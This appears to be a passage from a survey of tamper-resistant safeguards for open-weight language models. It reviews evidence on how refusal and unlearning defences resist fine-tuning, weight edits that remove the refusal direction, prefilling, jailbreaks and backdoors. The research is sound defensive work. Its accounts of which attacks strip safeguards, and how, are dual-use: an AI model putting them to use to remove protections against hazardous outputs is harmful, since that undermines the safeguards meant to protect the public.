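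## Tests of tamper-resistant models on attacks outside the training set

Tamirisa and colleagues chose both the attacks used in TAR's training and those used to test it. Other researchers have since attacked TAR and similar defences, some by repeating the original tests with small changes and others by using methods that involve no fine-tuning.

### Repeating the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first repeated three of the original fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model that TAR's developers had released, using the original code and settings. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and ran each attack five times.

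Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks left the model's score on hazardous biology questions near the 25% expected from guessing, and that the third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues got similar scores in some runs, but the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the undefended model's score. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, an attacker can repeat it until it works, but a single test run will miss the weakness 80% of the time.

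RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, had the same problem. Its developers had used the attack data in a fixed order, so repeating a test always gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the most successful of five attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates they tested.

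Slightly larger changes made the attacks on TAR more reliable. Replacing the developers' training code with a standard library generally helped them, and so did a small change to the training schedule. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works by making the first few steps of the attacker's training unstable, which would explain why these small changes matter. If they are right, TAR protects against some ways of fine-tuning more than against fine-tuning in general.

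Attacks with only harmless data had failed in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, but one of the altered attacks recovered much of the model's score using only harmless data and a different schedule. Since this attack used no hazardous text, the model must have kept much of the hazardous knowledge that TAR was supposed to suppress.

Qi and colleagues raised the score of the first released version of the biosecurity model above 45% without changing its weights. They put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its answers from the full text of its replies. A second version no longer had this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

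Qi and colleagues also criticise averaging results across test attacks. The first version of the TAR paper listed 28 test adversaries, 20 of which fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two of the 28 used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the technique that broke the safeguard, so it counted for 7% of the average.

### Two benchmarks that rank TAR differently

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare TAR with other defences. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, stayed close to the attacks TAR was built for. They adapted four fine-tuning attacks from the TAR paper, applied them with the same settings to 11 models, and tested each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Their score corresponds to

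$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

where $T$ is the length of the attack. $S(t)$ is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong after $t$ steps, and $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two prevents a model from scoring well just because it fails at everything.

TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161, which would still be lowest). An undefended eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.316. The other two defences were latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and scored 0.321, and representation rerouting, which scored 0.297. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no added tamper defence, scored highest, at 0.358.

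Over the whole attack, TAR averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for general accuracy. Both figures correspond to fewer correct answers than guessing would give. Guessing among four options would get about 75% of the hazardous questions wrong and about 25% of the general ones right, for a combined score of around 0.19. TAR's model probably often failed to give a valid answer, so its high safety score is weak evidence that it resisted the attack.

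The ranking of the other defences is uncertain too. Latent adversarial training beat the undefended model by 0.005, but changing the batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model was also a slightly newer Llama than the one the defences were built on. Dahlgren and Muhamed found the rankings were stable across their four attacks, but those attacks share a training method and differ mainly in their data, so this is weak evidence that the rankings would hold for other families of attack.

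*TamperBench* covers a wider range, with 21 models and nine attacks. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, and three use openly harmful data. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a prompt contains a particular kind of jailbreak. The last manipulates the model's internal representations without changing its weights. An automatic judge scores the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. An attack counts only if the model loses no more than 10% of its accuracy on a general test.

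In the first release, from February 2026, for every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.68. Jailbreak-tuning usually did the most damage. The benchmark included five defended versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Without an added defence, that model's worst score was 0.88. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.21. Triplet, which trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless text, lowered it by only 0.01, though it reduced the average score across malicious attacks by 0.25.

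*TamperBench* nevertheless named Triplet as a leading defence, mainly because it preserved general ability. Before any attack, Triplet's accuracy on the general test was about 44%, the same as the undefended model's, while TAR's was about 16%. The 10% limit is relative to each model's own accuracy before the attack, so TAR's harmfulness score does not reflect the ability the model had already lost.

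A revised version of the benchmark used more harmful data in several attacks, and TAR's worst-case advantage shrank to 0.12. But according to one of the two automatic judges, TAR did very well on average over malicious attacks, scoring 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model and 0.70 for the method behind Triplet. It also refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, while the undefended model and most other defences refused around 10%.

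TAR can rank near the top or at the bottom of a benchmark, depending on how the benchmark treats lost ability. Its refusals survived tampering better than those of most other defences in *TamperBench*. But the released model failed to give an answer letter to 22% of the general questions, and a more lenient grader raised its accuracy only to 24%.

### Why tuning the attacks changes the ranking

Dahlgren and Muhamed used fixed attack settings, while *TamperBench* ran a 40-trial search for settings for almost every pair of model and attack. The table shows why this difference matters, using invented success rates for one attack at three settings.

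| Defence | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average | Best setting for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 80% | 35% | 80% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% |

A benchmark ranks A well ahead of B whether it uses only the first setting or averages all three. But an attacker who tunes the attack to each defence will succeed 80% of the time against A and only 50% against B.

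Training against simulated adversaries can easily produce a defence that fails against attacks left out of the training. TAR's biosecurity model, for example, failed when it was attacked at a learning rate that its training had not included. Testing a defence with attack settings that worked well on an undefended model can make the defence look stronger than it is, because those settings may be close to the ones its developers simulated.

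A search for attacks needs a limit on how much ability the attacked model can lose. When *TamperBench* removed that limit, the most harmful version of one defended model had fallen from 40% accuracy on the general test to almost zero. Such a model may agree to every request, but its answers would be little use to an attacker.

A search of forty trials can still miss a successful attack, so the resulting scores are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. The attack on internal representations had no search because each run took so much compute, so its fairly mild effect on the larger models may understate the risk.

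### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Fine-tuning defences assume that an attacker will train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two attacks that involve no training. Abliteration edits the weights directly to remove the internal signal associated with refusal. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

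They tested TAR and SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. On one set of harmful requests, the weight edit raised the success rate against an eight-billion-parameter Llama model protected by SEAM from 2% to 73%. On two other sets, it raised the rate from 1% or less to more than 90%. The rate rose less with TAR, from 5% to 26% on the first set and from 4% to 62% on the second. Prefilling added at most 9 percentage points on models of this size.

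These figures count a request as answered if the model gave a harmful answer under any of 96 versions of the edit. Any single edited model may have answered fewer requests, but an attacker who keeps several versions can use whichever one works.

These tests show that a refusal safeguard is exposed to weight edits, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. How well TAR's biosecurity model would resist such an edit remains untested here, because the TAR models in these tests were trained to keep refusing after an attack rather than to suppress knowledge of a particular subject. Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported much weaker results for refusals. Kuo and colleagues also simulated between 4 and 16 fine-tuning steps, compared with 64 in the original biosecurity training.

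*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) reached a similar conclusion with other models. It tested a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small model with safety built into its pretraining, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack combined prefilling with a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The other removed the refusal signal from the model's internal representations. Both attacks substantially increased harmful answers, even though some of the safeguards were meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. The paper recommends testing prompts, representations and weights before release.

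### Training against one family and testing on another

Kuo and colleagues then simulated the weight edit during training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), uses the same two loops as TAR but a different attack in the inner loop. At each step, it tries several versions of the edit and selects the most damaging. It then updates the original weights so that the edited model is worse at producing harmful text.

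The table gives the success rates of fine-tuning and the weight edit on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Direct weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART, which simulates a weight edit, lowered the success rate of that attack by 34 points but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning, lowered the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 points and that of the weight edit by 16. TAR's protection possibly transferred in part because fine-tuning can change the weights in many ways, some of which may resemble the edit, whereas ART simulates only one narrow kind of change.

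Combining the two defences kept most of the benefit of each. Adding ART to TAR reduced the success rate of the weight edit from 83% to 67%, about the same rate as with ART alone. It also reduced the success rate of fine-tuning by a further 7 points, which is surprising because ART alone had no such effect. The drop could be chance, or ART may help only once TAR has weakened the fine-tuning attack.

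These results fit the idea behind the domain shattering dimension. If any large reduction counts as a pass, the undefended model fails both attacks, ART passes only the weight edit, TAR passes only fine-tuning, and the combination passes both. All four possible pass-fail patterns occur, so a developer should count the two attacks as separate adversaries. But this definition of a pass is generous, since the weight edit still succeeded against the combined defence two thirds of the time.

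The sizes of these effects are less certain than they appear in the table. In the paper's first experiment, which used the same requests and the same Llama model, the weight edit succeeded against TAR 26% of the time, compared with 83% in the table. Its success rate against the undefended model was also lower, at 85% compared with 99%. Differences between the two set-ups evidently affect the results a great deal, so the comparison within the table is more reliable than any single number in it.

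*TamperBench* provides some independent evidence that training against weight edits doesn't protect a model from fine-tuning. One of its defended models, ReFAT, was trained against a simulated removal of the refusal signal. After malicious tampering, mostly fine-tuning, it refused about as rarely as the undefended model.

Kuo and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, not on the Llama model in the table. ART reduced the success rate of the weight edit on Gemma from 93% to 49% but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to SEAM raised refusals from 3% to 9%, while adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%. Because these results are mixed and come from a small model, it is hard to predict how ART would affect refusals on a larger one.

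In one case in the Gemma tests, ART's protection also transferred to an attack it had not simulated. Prefilling succeeded 20% of the time against the undefended model and 5% after ART. Some of this drop may reflect the model's greater tendency to refuse.

### Can developers patch each weakness?

Defenders of this approach can reply that a developer only needs to add each successful attack to the training set. ART and the data schedule that Tamirisa and colleagues added to TAR both provide good evidence that this works against the added attack.

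Patches for one family of attacks may do little against another, and the simulated attack has to be strong enough. The revised version of *TamperBench* tested the importance of strength by tuning two defences against a weakened fine-tuning attack, with 30 trials for each to find the training settings that best resisted it. The tuned defences helped against the weakened attack but not against the full-strength one. One of them was the single-step version of TAR, so the full version might have done better.

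Timing is another problem, because a patch made after an open-weight model's release protects only the next model.

### The value of raising an attacker's costs

A safeguard that eventually fails may still deter attackers who lack time, money or skill. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR makes some fine-tuning attacks harder, and that a defence can be useful by making attacks harder on average even if it offers no security in the worst case. Such a defence could also keep people who fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose from removing its safeguards by accident.

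Repeating a fine-tuning attack until it works may take little extra compute. If an attack on TAR succeeded in one run out of five, an attacker would need five runs on average, and 14 for at least a 95% chance of success. At 1,000 steps each, those 14 runs would take 14,000 passes, less than a quarter of the roughly 60,750 estimated for training the TAR defence.

An attacker will also look for the easiest method, so making fine-tuning harder achieves little if a direct edit works. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, a single version of the edit, chosen in advance on other requests, succeeded against SEAM 58% of the time on the first set of requests. TAR offered more protection on that set, where a single version succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 5% without any attack, but the success rate reached 30% on another set. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 68.0%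 to 47.4%, and an attacker could avoid the extra work by choosing a different open-weight model of similar ability.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, like those for burglary-resistant safes. One standard rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify the attack families and the computing budget, and evaluators would tune every attack within that budget. TAR's biosecurity model could not earn such a rating for fine-tuning in general, because it fails against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common tool.

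## Replacing a long list of adversaries with a broader constraint

A developer who patches weaknesses one at a time has to simulate another adversary for every new kind of attack. Some researchers have instead tried to give the model a single property that would stop many attacks at once. They simulate few attacks or none, but they rely on an assumption about the attacks they leave out, and the defence fails against attacks that don't fit that assumption.

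### Penalizing sensitivity to one fine-tuning task

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that unlearning removed from a model, even if the new data is unrelated to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, treat a fine-tuning task as an environment and reuse the penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM). Their method, invariant unlearning, solves

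$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,\ell_i(w\circ\theta;\mathcal D_i)\big\|^2$$

The unlearning loss $\ell_u$ is low when the model has lost the hazardous knowledge and kept its other abilities. Each $\mathcal D_i$ is a fine-tuning dataset, and $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on it. As in IRM, the penalty is large if multiplying all the outputs by a number $w$ slightly above or below 1 would change that loss sharply. Unlike TAR, the method never fine-tunes a copy of the model during training.

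Wang and colleagues added the penalty to two standard unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values, and NPO treats hazardous text as examples of bad output. They used both methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a seven-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the resulting models on six ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics, sorting news articles and judging film reviews. The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions, where lower is better and guessing scores 25%. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three checkpoints in each run. The last column covers the three tasks that no version used in its penalty.

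| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After, all six tasks | After, three unused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 59% |
| RMU, penalty on mathematics | 32% | 35% | 36% |
| RMU, penalty on three datasets | 33% | 36% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| NPO, penalty on mathematics | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| NPO, penalty on three datasets | 47% | 48% | 49% |

The paper's headline 23% average improvement over RMU is a difference of 23 percentage points, between 58% and 35%. Mathematics was both the training task and one of the six tests, but leaving it out widens the gap slightly, to about 24 points. The improvement over NPO was 9 points.

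Using three datasets instead of one made almost no difference with RMU and gave worse results with NPO. Either way, each training step used 48 examples, so each of the three datasets supplied only 16. The comparison therefore shows the effect of dividing a fixed amount of data between environments, and doesn't rule out a benefit from adding more data. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra datasets also make the optimization harder, because unlearning must avoid conflict with all of them.

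The dataset needs to be unrelated to the hazardous subject. Using the hazardous text itself in the penalty gave weaker protection, probably because the unlearning loss pushes the model to fit that text poorly while the penalty favours a model that already fits it.

To see why one unrelated dataset might be enough, the researchers compared the direction in which unlearning moved the weights with the direction of the later fine-tuning. The cosine of the angle between two directions is −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are perpendicular. For NPO it was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning. With the penalty it was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights almost perpendicular to the unlearning direction. The model could still learn new tasks. After fine-tuning, the RMU model scored 42.0% on mathematics with the penalty and 42.4% without it.

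### One environment and the theory that asks for many

Invariant unlearning can succeed with one environment without contradicting Rosenfeld and colleagues, who showed that IRM needs more environments than there are misleading features. Their theory concerns when a learner can discard every cue whose meaning might change, even if it reverses. Invariant unlearning only has to keep a model ignorant of one subject while people fine-tune it for ordinary purposes. With a single dataset, IRM can't compare a cue's usefulness between environments, so the penalty must be helping in some other way. Wang and colleagues suggest that it makes the loss smoother.

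The six tasks may also amount to little more than one environment. RMU's accuracy on hazardous questions rose to 58% or 59% whichever task came next, so mathematics, news and film reviews all damaged the unlearning about equally. When environments are this similar, the domain shattering dimension can be very low, and one environment can represent the rest. The experiment makes this explanation plausible, but it covers only a few models, and the theorem requires the environments to be similar for every model that training might return.

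Invariant unlearning therefore doesn't try to cover many adversaries, but assumes that later fine-tuning will disturb the model in much the same way as the chosen task. That is reasonable for most companies adapting a model to their own work, but an attacker can fine-tune on hazardous text. Wang and colleagues simulated this attack with one pass through 60 examples. With RMU alone, accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 32% to 64%, the same as before unlearning. With the penalty, it rose to 46%, so the attack recovered a bit less than half of the lost knowledge. With a competing method, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the unlearning, accuracy rose only from 34% to 40%.

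On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, invariant unlearning matched TAR after ordinary fine-tuning: both scored 30% on hazardous questions. Invariant unlearning took about two hours to train, and TAR took about five days. However, all six tasks in this comparison were harmless, while TAR's simulated attacks are mostly meant to prepare a model for hazardous data. Based on these results, a developer worried about accidental damage would choose invariant unlearning, but the comparison provides little evidence about deliberate tampering.

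### Attacking the model's hidden activity

Latent adversarial training (LAT) simulates an attacker who changes the model's activations instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns the input into activations at a chosen layer, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns those activations into an output. Training then solves

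$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with the change $\delta_i$ moved from the input to the hidden layer. The idea is that many inputs can cause the same failure by producing similar activations, so one attack on the activations may represent them all. The simulated attacker can also produce activations that no real input would. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it may make up for inputs the developer didn't think of. They did not set out to stop attackers who can edit activations directly.

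One test of latent adversarial training (LAT) used an image classifier and 18 kinds of attack left out of training. Models trained with LAT were the most accurate under these attacks at any given accuracy on ordinary images. Most of the models saved while training on $L_p$ changes to the image were less robust to the new attacks than before that training. On a text classifier, LAT's advantage over perturbing the input's word vectors was only about 1%.

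Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one by comparing ordinary and robust performance, so these results are for LAT at the best layer they tried. A developer facing truly unknown attacks would have to choose the layer with some other test.

### Aiming the hidden attack at a harmful answer

The simulated attacker above pushes the model away from the right answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. Its attacker instead changes activations at several layers to make that harmful answer more likely, and training then makes the model refuse despite the change. The developer has to know what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't need examples of attacks that cause it.

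The table shows attack success rates for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. AutoPrompt is an older gradient attack related to GCG, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

| Attack | No added training | Refusal training | Refusal training with hidden attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
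| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Training included none of these jailbreaks, but adding the hidden attacks at least halved the success rate of each one compared with refusal training alone. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The last column also includes changes to the word vectors at the model's input, so the changes to deeper layers may not explain all of the improvement. On Llama 2, the full method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2, which runs GCG attacks during training, took more than 6,500 times as much.

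Sheshadri and colleagues also tried the version without a target. It did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others, so training against a specific harmful answer helped considerably. They could still jailbreak the model trained with a target by hand, for example by presenting a dangerous question as a school history topic.

Backdoors offer another test of unseen attacks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a particular trigger, and a developer cannot reproduce it without that trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five language models with planted backdoors to prefer harmless answers. This training alone had little success, but adding attacks on the models' hidden activations (latent adversarial training, or LAT) greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in all five models, even though the training did not use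 the triggers. Casper and colleagues had less consistent results, and in some configurations LAT made a language model more responsive to its trigger.

### Where the hidden attack falls short

Suppose LAT has trained a model to give the right output for a fixed-size image $x$ under every change of size up to $\varepsilon$ to the activations at the chosen layer. An altered image $x'$ then cannot fool the model if $\lVert f_\theta(x')-f_\theta(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon$, however the attacker produced $x'$. Coverage depends on the distance between activations, so the developer no longer has to list types of attack. The guarantee is lost if an attack moves the activations further than $\varepsilon$, or if the search during training misses a damaging change within that distance.

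The argument is less rigorous for text. A jailbreak may add hundreds of words to a request, and each added word has its own activations, so there is no simple distance between the original request and the jailbreak version. The good results above are therefore evidence that the method helps against those jailbreaks, but the argument does not guarantee such results.

Fine-tuning breaks the assumption more directly because it changes $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$ themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from a model, then trained it repeatedly on two examples of hazardous text. This training recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. In Wang and colleagues' tests with harmless fine-tuning, LAT lowered accuracy on hazardous questions only from 39% to 36%.

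An attacker with access to the activations can also exploit the changes LAT makes to them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For each version, they found the refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then removed that direction from the activations while the model answered harmful requests.

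The LAT version then refused 16.9% of the requests, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary chat model and 38.1% for a version trained on changes to its word vectors. The gap between LAT and the ordinary model is within the margin of error, but the 21-point gap between LAT and the third version is not. When the attack used a direction taken from the ordinary model, LAT gave better protection.

The likely cause is that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the LAT model, compared with about 54% in the ordinary model. A test that uses an attack taken from another model would therefore overstate how safe the LAT model is. Abbas and colleagues studied one model and one kind of edit, and they used untargeted LAT, so targeted LAT may behave differently.

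### Training the model to refuse without its refusal signal

If most jailbreaks weaken the same refusal signal, a developer can simulate them all by removing that signal. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, built a method called ReFAT on this idea. It repeats the following steps:

1. Run 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the model, and subtract the average activations for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. The result is the refusal feature, and the method recomputes it every four training steps because the model keeps changing.
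2. For a share of the harmful training requests, remove the part of the activations that lies along this feature.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, while also training it to answer harmless requests normally.

With $h$ for the activations at one layer and $\hat r$ for the refusal feature scaled to length 1, the simulated attack is

$$h' = h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

LAT searches for a damaging change at each step, while ReFAT calculates one directly. Yu and colleagues counted 11 forward and backward passes through the model in LAT for each ordinary training step. ReFAT needed only half a forward pass more than ordinary training.

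Yu and colleagues found that successful attacks of four kinds all moved the activations away from the refusal feature, and that restoring the feature stopped most of them. This evidence for a shared mechanism is similar to the steering evidence from Ball and colleagues, though the probes of Kirch and colleagues remain a reason for doubt. Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the feature is close to the worst possible change, based on a comparison with 99 random changes of the same size for each request. However, random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are a weak comparison, and a search might well find a worse change.

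The table gives their attack success rates for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. AutoDAN evolves prompts by repeatedly making small changes and selecting among the results. The last column shows the attack that ReFAT simulates in training.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written jailbreaks | Average of these four | Removing the refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 16.6% | 53.3% |
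| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 16.5% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 12.4% | 43.9% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 10.4% |

ReFAT trained on no jailbreak prompts, yet it roughly halved the average success rate of the four prompt attacks. It beat LAT by a small margin on those attacks and by a far larger one on the attack it had simulated, but the LAT model came from another team and was trained on different data. Attacks on other models still succeeded more often after ReFAT training. On Mistral-7B, AutoDAN's success rate fell to 28.5% and PAIR's to 21.8%, both from more than two thirds.

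Yu and colleagues examined some of the GCG prompts that still worked and found that many moved the conversation into another language or colloquial English. They had calculated the refusal feature mostly from requests in standard English, so it may not have captured how the model recognises harm in these other forms. They recommend calculating it from more varied requests. The method therefore still needs broad coverage, but in the requests that define the feature instead of the list of attacks.

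ReFAT also assumes that attackers leave the weights alone, which would explain why it did so little to preserve refusals in *TamperBench*.

### Simulating jailbroken activity without jailbreaks

ReFAT assumes that jailbreaks weaken one known signal. *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) searches for many directions instead. It builds on a method from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which learns changes to an early layer that have the largest possible effect on later layers. The search isn't given a target behaviour, but some of the changes it finds override safety training.

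The inner step of the ICML method takes the model's activations on harmful requests it refuses and pushes them along such directions to imitate a jailbroken state. The outer step trains a separate steering component that moves these simulated states back towards refusal and leaves activations on harmless requests unchanged. Repeating the two steps makes the simulation produce states that the steering does not yet handle.

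Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three language models and six families of jailbreak, although training had used no jailbreak prompts. As training continued, the simulated states also covered more of the directions in which real jailbreaks move the activations. This is one of the few attempts to measure coverage directly, but calculating it requires real jailbreaks, so it can't show how much of an unknown attack the simulation covers.

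The new method's main advantage over LAT may be that it wrongly refuses fewer requests. Papernotes' *Steering Beyond the Support*, a machine-written summary of the paper, gives average harmfulness scores on Llama 3 of 4.0 for the new method and 5.1 for LAT, compared with 14.9 for the undefended model. It reports wrongful refusal rates of 16–23% for the new method and 30–80% for LAT and representation rerouting. According to Papernotes, the paper acknowledges that jailbreaks written in ciphers may produce states that its simulation cannot reach, because the simulation only moves activations in straight lines.

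The method assumes that pushing refused requests along learned directions will produce the important jailbroken states. It also needs the steering component to run with the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave that component out. Attacks can also target defences in the activations directly. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* raised the rate of harmful answers from 6% to over 70% on 12 hardened models, some of them designed to resist such manipulation.

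### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

A safeguard added after pretraining usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where a new attack may reach it. *Deep Ignorance* tries to prevent the model from learning that knowledge, without simulating any adversary. It compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and set aside any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter discarded all of these documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder filter used a classifier to keep the harmless ones for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

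They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, and found that filtering did not reduce unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added later. Half of the attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the technique that broke TAR's biosecurity model. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, although it quickly undid representation rerouting.

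These attacks differ in method, but each requires teaching the model a subject it never learned, so the researchers did not need to simulate them. The approach still assumes that an attacker cannot easily supply what the filter removed. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search tool could find such passages itself, although a person with the same tool could also read them without the model.

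Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied passages, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

Computing power is also not much of a barrier to running 10,000 steps. One attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and the researchers accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good data may be harder to obtain. The datasets and tests in the benchmark that supplied their hazardous-biology text cost more than $200,000 in total, though the benchmark also covers other subjects. The researchers suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and that genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. They did not measure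 how a dataset's cost relates to the damage it can do.

The filter also has to recognise everything it is meant to exclude. The developer must name the dangerous subject before pretraining, and a document that avoids the listed terms will pass. The developer therefore has to anticipate documents instead of attacks, and correcting a mistake is expensive because the model must be trained again.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack with prompts. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that helping with a scientific task requires precise facts that only a small share of documents contain, whereas a model can write abuse or agree to a harmful request without special knowledge. If so, a developer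 who wants reliable refusals would still need some form of adversarial training.

Multiple-choice tests make it harder to judge how much these models know. On the original set of hazardous biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so *Deep Ignorance* removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and on this test the filtered models did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues measured unlearning with multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, so a score of 35% or 46% there may partly reflect good guessing.

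## Attackers who adapt, and adversaries added in rounds

A guarantee over random attacks describes how often a typical attack succeeds. It offers little protection against someone who studies the finished model, because that person is looking for the unusual attacks that do succeed.

Suppose exactly 1% of the attacks from some source beat a model. An attacker who knows nothing about the model and keeps drawing from that source needs 100 attempts on average to succeed. With 299 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To certify a 1% limit, a developer must test the model on the same number of attacks without a failure. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or publish it, and the success rate against that model can rise from 1% to nearly 100%.

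Attackers who adapt usually find a successful attack faster than those who try attacks at random. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking language model a fixed number of queries to a defending one. The attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each reply than when it made independent attempts, especially when it had many queries. They also let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that attackers outside the laboratories publicly broke representation rerouting within hours of its release.

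### A known list of attacks

If the developer can list every attack, game theory offers a way to prepare for an attacker who will choose the best one. The developer chooses a defence, the attacker chooses one of $N$ attacks, and the attacker's score is the loss $\ell_i(\theta)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack success rate is one such loss. The method works in rounds:

1. Give every attack a weight, starting with equal weights.
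2. Train a defence that does as well as possible against the weighted mix of attacks. This is called a best response.
3. Raise the weights of the attacks that did well against that defence, and return to step 2.

After $T$ rounds, the developer keeps all $T$ defences and picks one at random whenever the system is used. The weight of attack $i$ in round $t$ is

$$w_t(i)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\ell_i(\theta_s)\Big)$$

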